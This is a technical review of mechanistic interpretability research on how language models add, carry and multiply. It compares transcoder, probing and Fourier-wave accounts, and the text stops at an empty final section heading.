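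*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the model lacks. The model replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. Two simple neurons per position can do this, one for positive and one for negative numbers, and a transcoder normally recovers them. Olah made one list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for that list, although the model treats it like any other. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. Adding a penalty for differences in how the transcoder and the model respond to small input changes largely removed the feature.

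Olah calls the note preliminary, and it doesn't test addition. Still, some sums are much more common in text than others, so a dictionary could contain features for particular sums even when the model computes those sums by a general rule.

Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation look shallower than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small model that performs logical operations and whose true mechanism is known. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which exists because an early feature can write directly to many later layers. The model may therefore take more steps to get from 36 and 59 to 95 than the graph shows.

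### Cutting a circle into features

A sparse dictionary may capture the right mechanism but describe it in an unnecessarily complicated way. If a model stores the last digit as an angle on a circle, two coordinates describe all ten digits. Feature activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs four features to cover the circle along its two axes, one for each direction, and most digits need two of them at once. With ten features, each pointing at one digit, the reconstruction is just as good and only one feature has to be active at a time. The penalty for active features favours using ten, so we would find a separate feature for "ends in 5" even if the model used an angle.

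In experiments with an artificial circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that each autoencoder feature covered one arc, whether the autoencoder had 4, 8 or 24 features. Adding features slightly improved the training score. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the same pattern for years and days of the week. The activations form smooth curves, and the dictionary covers each curve with many features, each of which responds to only a small part of it.

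In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found that it represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, which the dictionary divides among a family of features. They compare these features to place cells, brain cells active when an animal is in a particular location.

Feature splitting can make a general rule look like a list of special cases. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that favour later years over earlier ones for a wide range of starting years, but one transcoder feature affected the output only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and another only for 1711. However, Goodfire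 selected its features using only the 1711 prompt, which may have favoured narrow ones.

Haiku's lookup features could be pieces of a circle too, and the experiment with the journal *Polymer* can't rule this out. If the model uses a table, swapping the "6 and 9" feature for "9 and 9" should change the last digit from 5 to 8, but so would moving three steps around a circle of ten. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They also point out that circles don't explain everything, since some important features respond to numbers starting with 9 or 95, which waves describe poorly.

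*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines three transcoders for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 neurons write the sum onto circles of six periods. Depending on the transcoder, 48, 50 or 87 features do the same job with the same periods, and most of them closely match individual neurons. Ablating the 87 features reduced addition accuracy to 30.6%, while zeroing the 28 neurons reduced it to 23.6%.

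The parallelogram constraint is another reason to be cautious about lookup features. It applies to any unit that compares one sum of inputs with a threshold, as every transcoder feature does. Llama's neurons instead multiply two quantities. If one is positive for sums of at least 5 and the other for sums of at most 5, their product can be positive only when the sum is exactly 5. A transcoder would need several features to imitate that neuron, such as one for 1+4 and another for 2+3, and these would look like entries in a lookup table.

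Ameisen and colleagues say that the constraint applies to the neurons of the models they studied, so Haiku must have an intermediate step between separate operands and their sum. That step could work without a table of digit pairs, as it does in the small Pizza networks, where each intermediate neuron responds to a wave in both numbers and the neurons' combined output gives the sum.

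## Carries, long numbers and errors

Most of the sums so far had answers of two or three digits. Longer sums are harder because a model writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. For example, 24,738 + 35,261 is 59,999, but 24,738 + 35,262 is 60,000. The problems differ only in their last digit, yet a model that writes one digit at a time has to start with 5 in one case and 6 in the other.

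Whether a column receives a carry usually depends only on the column to its right. If the two digits there add up to 8 or less, they never produce a carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, they always do. If they add up to 9, they produce a carry only when that column receives one itself. In 24,738 + 35,262, the last column adds up to 10, and the carry passes through three columns that add up to 9 (3+6, 7+2 and 4+5) before it reaches the first digit.

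### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), propose that language models look at the next column and no further. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in that column and $k$ the number of operands. The largest carry the column can receive is $c_{max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$, so the carry that comes out is one of

$$\left\lfloor \tfrac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \tfrac{t + c_{max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

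If the two values agree, the rule uses that value. If they differ, it picks one at random. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry is 1 whether or not the units carry. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units and the rule picks 0 or 1 at random.

Two digits have 19 possible sums, and only one of them forces a guess. Treating the 19 sums as equally likely, the researchers predict that the first digit is right in 18.5 out of 19 cases, or 97.4%. More operands allow larger carries and more ambiguous sums, so the predicted accuracy drops to 87.8% for four operands and about 55% for ten. The accuracy of Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models roughly matched these predictions, but fell below them with about eight or more operands.

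The curve is less exact than it looks. With two operands and random digits, the most common column sum is 9, which occurs 10% of the time, so the rule should be right about 95% of the time. Without a solved example in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B got 92.2% of first digits right, Mistral 94.0% and Gemma 2 9B 98.8%, which is above the rule's 95%. The rule doesn't set a strict limit, because a model can guess better than at random. For example, with four operands, a column sum of 27 produces a carry of 3 only if it receives a carry of 3, which happens about 2% of the time with random digits.

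A more direct test compares problems with different carries. The table gives accuracy on the first digit, with 100 problems in each row.

| Problem | Example | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens not 9 | 231 + 124 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
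| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 68% | 94% | 77% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 75% | 80% | 71% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts them, but there are fewer than it predicts. A model that did not use the units could not tell the cases in the last two rows apart. However often it predicted a carry, its accuracies in those rows would add up to about 100%. The three models' accuracies add up to 143%, 174% and 148%, so all three must use some information from the units.

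Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, got at least 99% of first digits right in every row. With six-digit numbers, a carry may have to cross from the second answer token into the first. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when that carry had to pass through a 9. The 70B version got this digit right in 79% of problems without carries, 67% with a carry from the next column, and 48% with a carry that came through a 9.

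Baeumel and colleagues also intervened in Gemma 2 9B, using MLP units that an earlier paper from the same group, *Modular Arithmetic*, had associated with the tens digit. Just before the model wrote the first digit of 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced those units' activations in layers 28 to 31 with activations from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. Across 200 such interventions, the probability of the original first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8. The model therefore uses information about the next column to determine whether to carry. The experiment doesn't test how much the model uses the columns after that.

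### The order in which digits and carries become readable

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on the residual stream of Llama 3 8B Instruct to find out at which layer each part of a sum becomes readable. The probes were trained at every layer, on the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 347+231 = ".

| What the probe or lens reads | Layers |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt has the form a+b, b+a or a+a | Nearly perfect by 14 |
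| Whether a given column produces a carry | Rises from 14, nearly perfect by 19 |
| The sum | Rises sharply around 16, nearly perfect from 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | Stable and high after about 28 |
| The correct token, as the logit lens's top choice | First appears between 23 and 31 |

The jump between layers 16 and 19 agrees with two earlier results on Llama. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer only from layer 16 onwards, and Feucht and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 18 writes the sum.

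Yan interprets the late rise in probe accuracy for individual digits as a separate stage, in which the model turns a finished result into digits. The probe results are weak evidence for this. In the sum experiment, each probe had to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, so a probe that succeeds at layer 19 has already read that digit. The sum probes also had 4,000 problems for each range, while the digit probes had 1,000, so the digits may only have been harder to learn.

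Yan acknowledges that the whole analysis is correlational, so the model may not use the carries that the probes decode. Since the operands determine every carry, a probe could also predict the carries from the operands' digits.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, on addition and multiplication with operands up to 99, in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. For each quantity, such as a carry or a digit of the answer, they found the directions at "=" that encode it and fitted several shapes to the activations there. They then removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as the quantity's own if the evidence for it got stronger, and as inherited otherwise.

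The quantity being tested had a shape of its own in only 19% of 1,330 tests. Carries and answer digits had none in any of their 217 tests. The method makes this somewhat likely, because removing the directions for a column's partial product also removes those for any digit that depends entirely on it. Still, even if a probe can easily read a carry, the model may not represent it as a separate variable.

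The study also refines the helix description. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best-fitting shape was either a torus, which combines two circles, or a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number. Removing a fitted shape's directions lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, 61% of the drop from removing all the directions that encode the quantity. Kumar and colleagues analysed only problems that the models got right, so their results don't explain the models' errors.

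Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that larger sums appear in later layers. They applied the logit lens after every attention block and MLP of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open 44-layer model. Answers below 100 became the top choice around layers 32 to 34, while answers up to 520 usually did so only in the last layer. The operands appeared after attention blocks but never after MLPs, which fits the separate roles for attention and MLPs that other studies found by patching.

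In 64% of problems, the lens showed one operand but never showed the other in the same place. The researchers suggest that the model treats one operand as the argument of a function and holds the other in some less explicit form. A simpler explanation is that the lens misses information that doesn't point towards number tokens. The model got at most 12% of three-operand problems right, and in 62% of these problems the lens showed no more than one operand at the last position. Some failures on longer problems may therefore start before any carrying, because too little of the input reaches that position.

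### A carry as a noisy quantity

The lookahead rule treats a carry as either known or unknown. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) instead treats it as a quantity that a model estimates with some error. The paper studies Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

The raw sum $r_p$ is the sum of the three digits in column $p$, without any carry. Columns count from the left, so $r_{p+1}$ belongs to the next column to the right. The carry potential of column $p$ is

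$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

and the true carry into the column is $\Phi_p$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The hundreds digit therefore has $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$ and receives a carry of 1. Its raw sum is 5, so the digit is 6, and the answer is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model has only a noisy estimate, $\hat\Phi = \Phi + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model rounds this estimate down, so it makes a mistake when the noise pushes $\Phi$ past a whole number. With $\delta$ for the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the probability of a mistake is

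$$P(\text{error}\mid\Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers false ones.

The best fit to Qwen3-4B's errors has $\sigma \approx 0.05$. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the potential of 1.51 is almost ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so the predicted error rate is practically zero.

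One of the model's real mistakes is a borderline case. For 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401, the correct answer is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is the millions digit, where it wrote 9 instead of 8. The last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, so $\Phi$ is 0.899 and the true carry is 0, but the model behaved as if the carry were 1. The distance to the threshold is 0.101, or about two standard deviations, and the formula gives an error rate of 2.2%. At $\Phi = 0.99$ the error rate would be 42%.

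Across all the problems, the error rate is high near whole numbers and lowest about halfway between them, as predicted. The formula explains 80% of its variation. The fit covers only answers that are off by one, but these make up 93% of all errors at the fifth digit, for example. The pattern also appears in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, with an $R^2$ of about 0.7. It doesn't hold for the first and last digits of an answer.

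The noise grows quickly with the number of operands. The fitted $\sigma$ is 0.05 for three numbers, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5% even halfway between two thresholds.

The noise model may also explain the excess of correct answers in the lookahead experiments. If the tens digits of two three-digit numbers add up to 9, $\Phi$ lies between 0.90 and 0.99 without a carry from the units and between 1.00 and 1.08 with one. For random digits and $\sigma = 0.05$, the formula predicts 76% correct without the carry and 68% with it. Gemma 2 2B got 75% and 68%. The match may be luck, because the value of $\sigma$ comes from another model adding three much longer numbers. But a noisy estimate produces something like a one-column lookahead, because each further column counts for a tenth as much as the one before and is soon too small to matter next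 to the noise.

The two accounts predict different error rates for 250 + 141 and 256 + 142. Under the lookahead rule, each problem has a 50% chance of error. Under the noise model, the potentials are 0.91 and 0.98, so the error rates should be about 4% and 34%. Sorting the lookahead problems by their units digits would show which account is right.

### Right digits behind wrong answers

The evidence so far for the noise model is behavioural. To look for the carry potential inside Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues plotted its final-layer activations at the fifth digit of the answer. The points form ten clusters, one for each digit the model writes, and within each cluster the points are grouped by the true carry. Points with the same raw sum lie on a path through neighbouring clusters. With a raw sum of 3, the path runs from 3 through 4 to 5 as the carry rises from 0 to 2. Position along the path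 follows $\Phi$, and the errors lie mostly in the gaps between clusters. The plots compress 2,560 dimensions into two, which can create false patterns, but distances in the original space show the same order.

The researchers also pushed activations along one such path, from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5. Of four sample activations, the two that had produced errors changed their digit after a smaller push than the two from inside a cluster. This is weak evidence about the carry, because moving a final-layer activation towards the cluster for 5 should raise the logit of 5 regardless of what produced the clusters.

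Linear probes on the same activations recovered several quantities:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model is about to write | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the raw sum | 98.6% |
| True carry into the column | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Whether the model is about to make a mistake | 82.4% |

The figure for the correct digit is weak evidence about mistakes, because the model's own output is usually correct. On a set where half the outputs were wrong, a probe recovered the complete raw sum 89% of the time, so the model usually still encodes the right column sum when it errs. But when the researchers replaced the model's output with a probe's reading of the correct digit, they repaired only 32% of the wrong digits.

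Their correction method uses one probe for the raw sum and another for $\Phi$. A carry counts as plausible if it fits some value within 0.1 of the estimated $\Phi$. The method keeps the model's digit if the raw sum plus a plausible carry produces it, and otherwise replaces it with the digit that the two probes imply. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged.

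The gain shows only that the probes contain useful information, although Wen and colleagues consider it causal support for their account. The method overrides the output from outside and doesn't change anything the model computes. At the fifth digit, it repaired 96 of 657 off-by-one errors (15%), the kind the noise model is about, and 12 of 48 other errors (25%). The lower rate for off-by-one errors is understandable, since the tolerance of 0.1 makes the method accept either digit when $\Phi$ is close to a threshold.

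A variant without the tolerance separates the two sources of error better. With both probes, 86.7% of digits were correct. Supplying the true raw sum raised accuracy to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%, so most of the lost accuracy comes from the carry.

The researchers haven't identified the components that compute $\Phi$ or add the noise. In Qwen3-4B, raw sums and carries both become readable at layer 24 of 36, without the sequence of stages Yan describes for Llama. Carry information rises in clear steps after attention blocks, and the MLPs mostly follow. The logit lens shows the digit only from about layer 30.

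### What errors reveal about the mechanism

If a model estimates a continuous quantity with some noise, its errors should become steadily more common as the quantity nears a threshold, and most should be off by one. If it relies on many separate rules and some are missing or weak, its errors should be scattered over problems that have little in common, and its wrong answers could be far off.

The evidence favours the view that models represent carries in long sums as a noisy quantity. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in much larger models. They asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that could not run code. Two types of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those by GPT-5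 and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One type of error is a false carry from a column that totals 9, or a missed carry from a column that totals 10. These totals include the incoming carry, so they correspond to potentials between 0.9 and 1.1, where the noise model also predicts most errors. Such columns seem to fail independently. If each fails with probability $p$, a sum with $n$ of them has no carry errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum total 9 or 10, so with $p = 1\%$, a 50-digit sum would have no carry errors about 90% of the time.

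In the other type of error, the model adds digits from mismatched columns, as if one number had shifted sideways, and carries are not involved. These errors are the most common type in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they are often linked to how the tokeniser splits numbers. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits and is noticeably more accurate when their length is a multiple of three, which a noisy carry cannot explain.

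*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports another pattern that a symmetric noise model doesn't predict. At three stages of post-training, problems with a carry through every column were the easiest (96.8% to 100% correct), and problems whose digits look likely to produce a long carry chain but don't were the hardest (65.6% to 73.8%). The model seems to have learned to associate certain digit patterns with carrying. However, the figures combine direct answers with answers the model worked out in writing, so they don't isolate what happens in a single run.

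A smooth error curve doesn't prove that the model has a single variable for the carry potential, because many separate rules could produce a similar curve. If many neurons each respond to a range of sums, and their ranges end at slightly different points, their combined effect would change gradually around the threshold. Small variations in their activations would then cause errors there, as noise in a single continuous variable would. Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristic neurons give the correct answer slightly less support on failed prompts, which fits either explanation.

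### Multiplication and current models

In long multiplication, each digit depends on many more products. For numbers with digits $a_i$ and $b_j$, counted from the right, the running total for digit $k$ of the answer is

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

and the digit is the remainder of $\hat c_k$ on division by 10. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small two-layer transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. The models wrote the last digit first, so they didn't have to anticipate carries. With ordinary training they still got fewer than 1% of the products right. They learned the outer digits but never the four in the middle, and a 12-layer model did no better.

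The same small design reached 100% when training started with written intermediate steps and gradually removed them. Its attention heads learned to store products of digit pairs at earlier positions and collect them later, and it represented digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2. Another model reached 99% without any written steps, because the researchers also trained it to predict $\hat c_k$ from its attention outputs. The design can represent the computation, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. Bai and colleagues attribute this failure to the distance between the digits that have to interact. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this and attributes the failure to writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters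 is enough.

At least one large model can now do most four-digit multiplications without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) switched off reasoning in 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of them, the open model Qwen3.5-397B, got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right after seeing ten solved examples, but it solved almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations.

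The studies that look inside a model mostly cover models with 4 to 20 billion weights, which are much older and smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Nobody has shown that the largest models handle carries in the same way.

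## Does the collection of small contributions have a short description?

Two groups studied addition in GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of memorised rules and conclude that the models use no single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one algorithm, which adds angles on circles. Feucht and colleagues' findings are closer to Kantamneni and Tegmark's. The 28 neurons they describe in Llama 3.1 8B form six groups by period, and Goodfire's summary of the work describes a separate small sum on each circle. For 6 + 8, the result is 0 on the circle with period 2 and 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10.

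Nikankin and colleagues accept that some heuristics rely on Fourier features, but they call the Fourier account "only a partial view". Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be one method among several. They think Llama 3.1 8B probably uses a modified version of it, partly because the heuristics study found patterns in Llama's neurons that they had not seen in GPT-J.

The lack of order is not evidence against an algorithm. In the small networks that learn modular addition, the logits are also an unordered sum, with one cosine for each frequency. That sum has a short description because all its terms have the same form and differ only in frequency. The dispute is therefore about whether the rules in a language model are similarly related.

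### A last digit written as waves

Take the rule "the sum $n$ ends in 5", with the value 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't. This equals

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-5)}{10}$$

If $n$ ends in 5, all ten cosines are 1. For any other $n$, they cancel. On whole numbers, the terms for $k$ and $10-k$ are identical, so the formula contains a constant and five different waves, with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The helix has only three of these periods. Keeping those three and the constant leaves

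$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1+2\cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{10}+2\cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{5}+\cos\pi(n-5)\right)$$

| Last digit of the sum | Exact rule | Constant and periods 10, 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 or 6 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 or 7 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 or 8 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 1 or 9 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right digit still leads by 0.38, so a neuron that is active only above 0.4 would follow the exact rule. But the wrong digits are no longer equal, so the two accounts make different predictions. We would expect a separate rule for sums ending in 5 to treat 4 and 8 alike, whereas the three waves raise 4 and lower 8. When Du and colleagues changed last digits by setting neurons, they could easily change 0 to 1 or 9 but had difficulty changing it to 4, which fits the wave account better.

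Rewriting one rule as a sum of waves proves little, because any sequence of numbers can be written that way. If a neuron had arbitrary scores for the thousand answers from 0 to 999, describing them would take a thousand wave coefficients. The description gets shorter only if the same few periods work for all the rules. With a constant and the six periods that Feucht and colleagues found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), 12 numbers determine all of a neuron's thousand scores.

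### How a wave gets a rule's label

The program that Nikankin and colleagues used to label neurons can't distinguish a neuron that follows a wave from one that follows a rule such as "the result ends in 5". For example, a neuron's activation could be a wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5, with the negative half set to zero, and its output vector could promote answers in the same pattern. The program ranks the prompts by the activation times how strongly the output vector promotes the answer, then compares the top tenth with the prompts that fit the rule. The two sets are identical, so the neuron gets a perfect score, even though its activation on sums ending in 4 or 6 is 81% of its maximum.

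A similar neuron with period 5 would be equally active on sums ending in 0 and in 5. It would score about 0.5 for either digit, below the threshold of 0.6. The original study's rules include remainders on division by 5, so the neuron would get a label under those rules. Du and colleagues tested only single digits and could label 21% of their neurons. Neurons with wave-shaped activity would produce such a gap, but nobody has checked whether they caused it.

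### Ranges need slower waves

A rule that holds for $L$ consecutive numbers out of every $N$ contains a wave with period $N/k$ whose height is

$$\frac{2}{N}\left|\frac{\sin(\pi kL/N)}{\sin(\pi k/N)}\right|$$

for periods longer than 2. This is zero whenever $L$ is a multiple of the period, and the same holds for period 2. For example, the 30 numbers from 50 to 79 contain every last digit three times, so waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 contribute nothing to that range.

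If this range repeats every 100 numbers, the wave with period 100 accounts for 63% of its variation, the one with period 50 for 22% and the one with period 20 for 4%. These three waves and the constant add up to a smooth hump, with a value of 0.99 in the middle of the range, 0.56 at 50 and 0.46 at 49. Adding shorter waves would make the edges steeper.

The tens digit is harder to represent than the last digit. "The tens digit is 5" covers a range of only ten numbers, and with the same three waves its value is 0.47 at 50 and 0.41 at 49. A little noise would confuse these two numbers, because the margin between them is about 0.06, compared with 0.38 for last digits. This may be why Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama that identify last digits almost perfectly but tens digits less precisely.

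All six periods divide 100, so no combination of these waves can distinguish 150–179 from 250–279. For a range of exactly 100 numbers, such as 200 to 299, the waves contribute nothing. Nikankin and colleagues included ranges of this length in their tests. A model that uses such rules needs a longer wave or a direction for size. GPT-J may have the longer wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 200 was a common period in the answers GPT-J's neurons promote, and suggest that this wave separates sums below 100 from larger ones.

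Other rules may not fit the six periods:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 3, 7, 9, 11 or 13 | Waves with those periods |
| The result is exactly one number | Waves of all periods, at equal strength |
| Hundreds digit 1 and last digit 2 | Products of waves, which have new periods |
| Both operands are equal | Waves in $a-b$, which the formula for GPT-J's neurons lacks |

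Multiplying a wave with period 10 by one with period 1,000 gives two waves, with periods of 9.9 and 10.1. Llama's gated neurons can multiply two quantities, so a combined rule may still have a simple description in Llama.

These exceptions seem to matter less for addition than for other operations. The neuron labeled "divisible by 8" came from subtraction and the one labeled "divisible by 13" from multiplication. In their addition experiments, Arora and colleagues searched for neurons that track remainders on division by 3, 7 or 9 and found none. Naganna and colleagues classified the neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for addition written in symbols, as word problems and as code. For sums in symbols, these neurons had 2,304 labels, of which 808 were digit patterns of the result, 596 were remainders of the result and 387 were ranges of the result. Only 22 were for an exact result, and none was for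 equal operands. The 596 remainder labels are not broken down by divisor, so we don't know how many fit the six periods.

### What 27 numbers per neuron buy

The neuron formula for GPT-J allows a rough measurement of how short a description can be. It has 27 values per neuron, so for 4,587 neurons this gives

$$27 \times 4{,}587 = 123{,}849$$

fitted numbers, compared with $4{,}096 \times 4{,}587 \approx 18.8$ million input weights. The formula is about 152 times shorter. (Four of the 27 numbers are redundant, because the linear term in $a+b$ repeats those in $a$ and $b$, and because shifting a wave with period 2 only changes its height on whole numbers.)

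This ratio overstates the saving, because the input weights also have to work for every other kind of text. A fairer comparison replaces the waves with a table that gives each neuron one free value for every $a$, every $b$ and every $a+b$. That takes 100 + 100 + 199 = 399 numbers, about a tenth of 4,096. The table would fit the same prompts at least as well, because it can reproduce any combination of the waves. The waves therefore account for only the remaining factor of about 15.

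The description is also incomplete because it leaves the neurons' output vectors unchanged, and these contain another 18.8 million weights. Each step also reduces performance. With only the 4,587 neurons active, GPT-J completed 80% of the prompts. The fits kept about 75% of that performance, or roughly 60% of the prompts.

Whether a formula with 124,000 numbers is a short description depends on what it is used to predict. At 8 bits each, the numbers take up about a million bits. A list of GPT-J's answers to all 10,000 prompts takes up only about 80,000 bits, so the list would be the better description if only the answers mattered. The formula is worth its length because it also predicts the input to every neuron on every prompt, nearly 46 million values, and can help predict what happens when someone changes a neuron.

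The description of GPT-J's neurons is still a list of 27 numbers per neuron, so it grows with the number of neurons. The integral for small modular networks doesn't grow, because it only requires the neurons' phases to be evenly spread. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives a similar arrangement from the training process of a two-layer network with squared activations, in which neurons group by frequency and their phases spread out within each group. If GPT-J's neurons followed a similar pattern, a few numbers per period could replace the 27 per neuron.

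### Mistakes that both accounts predict

A good short description should also predict mistakes. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Answers that are 10 too low were not especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. They should have been if the cause were carrying, as Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected.

The most common dominant period was 10, so the model's final logits also favour the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one. The logits tend to fall as the answer gets larger, which explains why low answers are more common than high ones.

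This supports the wave account but doesn't rule out the heuristics. A collection of heuristics with reliable rules for the last digit and weaker rules for ranges would produce the same mistakes. A test that separates the accounts has to measure more than which wrong answer the model gives.

### Why 28, 3,200 and 4,587 are not rival counts

The three studies report very different numbers of neurons, and it is tempting to treat the smallest as the most compact explanation. But the numbers come from different tests:

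| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept | 3,200 per operator | 4,587 | 28 |
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Operands | 0–300 | 0–99 | 1–100 |
| Layers tested | Last 16 of 32 | All 28 | Layer 18 |
| Basis for selection | Effect of patching | Effect estimated from gradients | Direction of the output vector |
| Other neurons in those layers | Set to their average | Set to their average | Set to zero |
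| Measure of success | Correct logit relative to the highest logit | Share of prompts completed | Accuracy |

Dividing by the number of layers narrows the gap, to 200, 164 and 28 neurons per layer. The remaining difference doesn't show that Llama 3.1 8B is simpler, because Feucht and colleagues left the other 31 MLPs intact, and these could make up for some of what layer 18 lost. In the other two studies, the losses could build up from layer to layer.

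Keeping only the 28 neurons in layer 18 preserved 91% of the model's original accuracy on addition. If doing the same in each of 16 layers preserved 91% of the remaining accuracy, less than a quarter of the original would be left. The real losses may not multiply this way, but the result for one layer is no evidence that 28 neurons per layer would be enough throughout the model.

The measures of success also differ in strictness, so 3,200 neurons could be enough by one measure and too few by another. A fair comparison would use the same model, prompts and measure, and report performance at many circuit sizes instead of a single threshold.

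### The case for an irreducible remainder

Nikankin and colleagues could not classify 9% of their neurons. The share was larger among the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three formats, where 190 of the 784 neurons for addition, about a quarter, got no label. The researchers had selected all these neurons for their influence on the answer, so the unlabeled ones are not marginal.

The wave account also fails in some cases. The fits for GPT-J's neurons lose a quarter of the performance, the helix does worse than principal components on three of six tasks, and steering Llama 3.1 8B with the circles required enlarging them tenfold.

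Training may not produce circles. Fu and colleagues point out that a model that writes a long sum in three-digit tokens has to compute each token modulo 1,000, which favours circles. A model that writes the whole sum as one token can use several strategies. When they trained single-token models from scratch, whether Fourier features appeared depended on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. A model trained on ordinary text might therefore learn a mixture of strategies that no single formula covers.

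Redundancy makes a mixture of methods hard to detect. Suppose two groups of neurons use different methods, and each raises the right answer's score 3 points above that of its closest competitor. If researchers describe one group perfectly and remove everything else, the model still answers correctly, so their account looks complete even though it covers only half of the computation. Removing the described group instead would reveal the problem, because accuracy would hardly change.

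The 28 neurons in layer 18 largely pass that second check, since addition mostly fails without them, but this doesn't settle the question for the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once is too easy a test. An explanation should also hold when only some of those parts are removed, or when they are only partly removed, because they may cancel each other out when they act together. In a post about the work, they write that their experience with this stricter test casts some doubt on the subnetworks other methods find.

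Research outside arithmetic gives little reason to expect that every part has a short description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied a transformer with few nonzero weights and found a single short description for 12% to 31% of its weights. The other weights may need longer descriptions or make sense only in groups, so the result doesn't show that they are irreducible.

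### What the remainder could be instead

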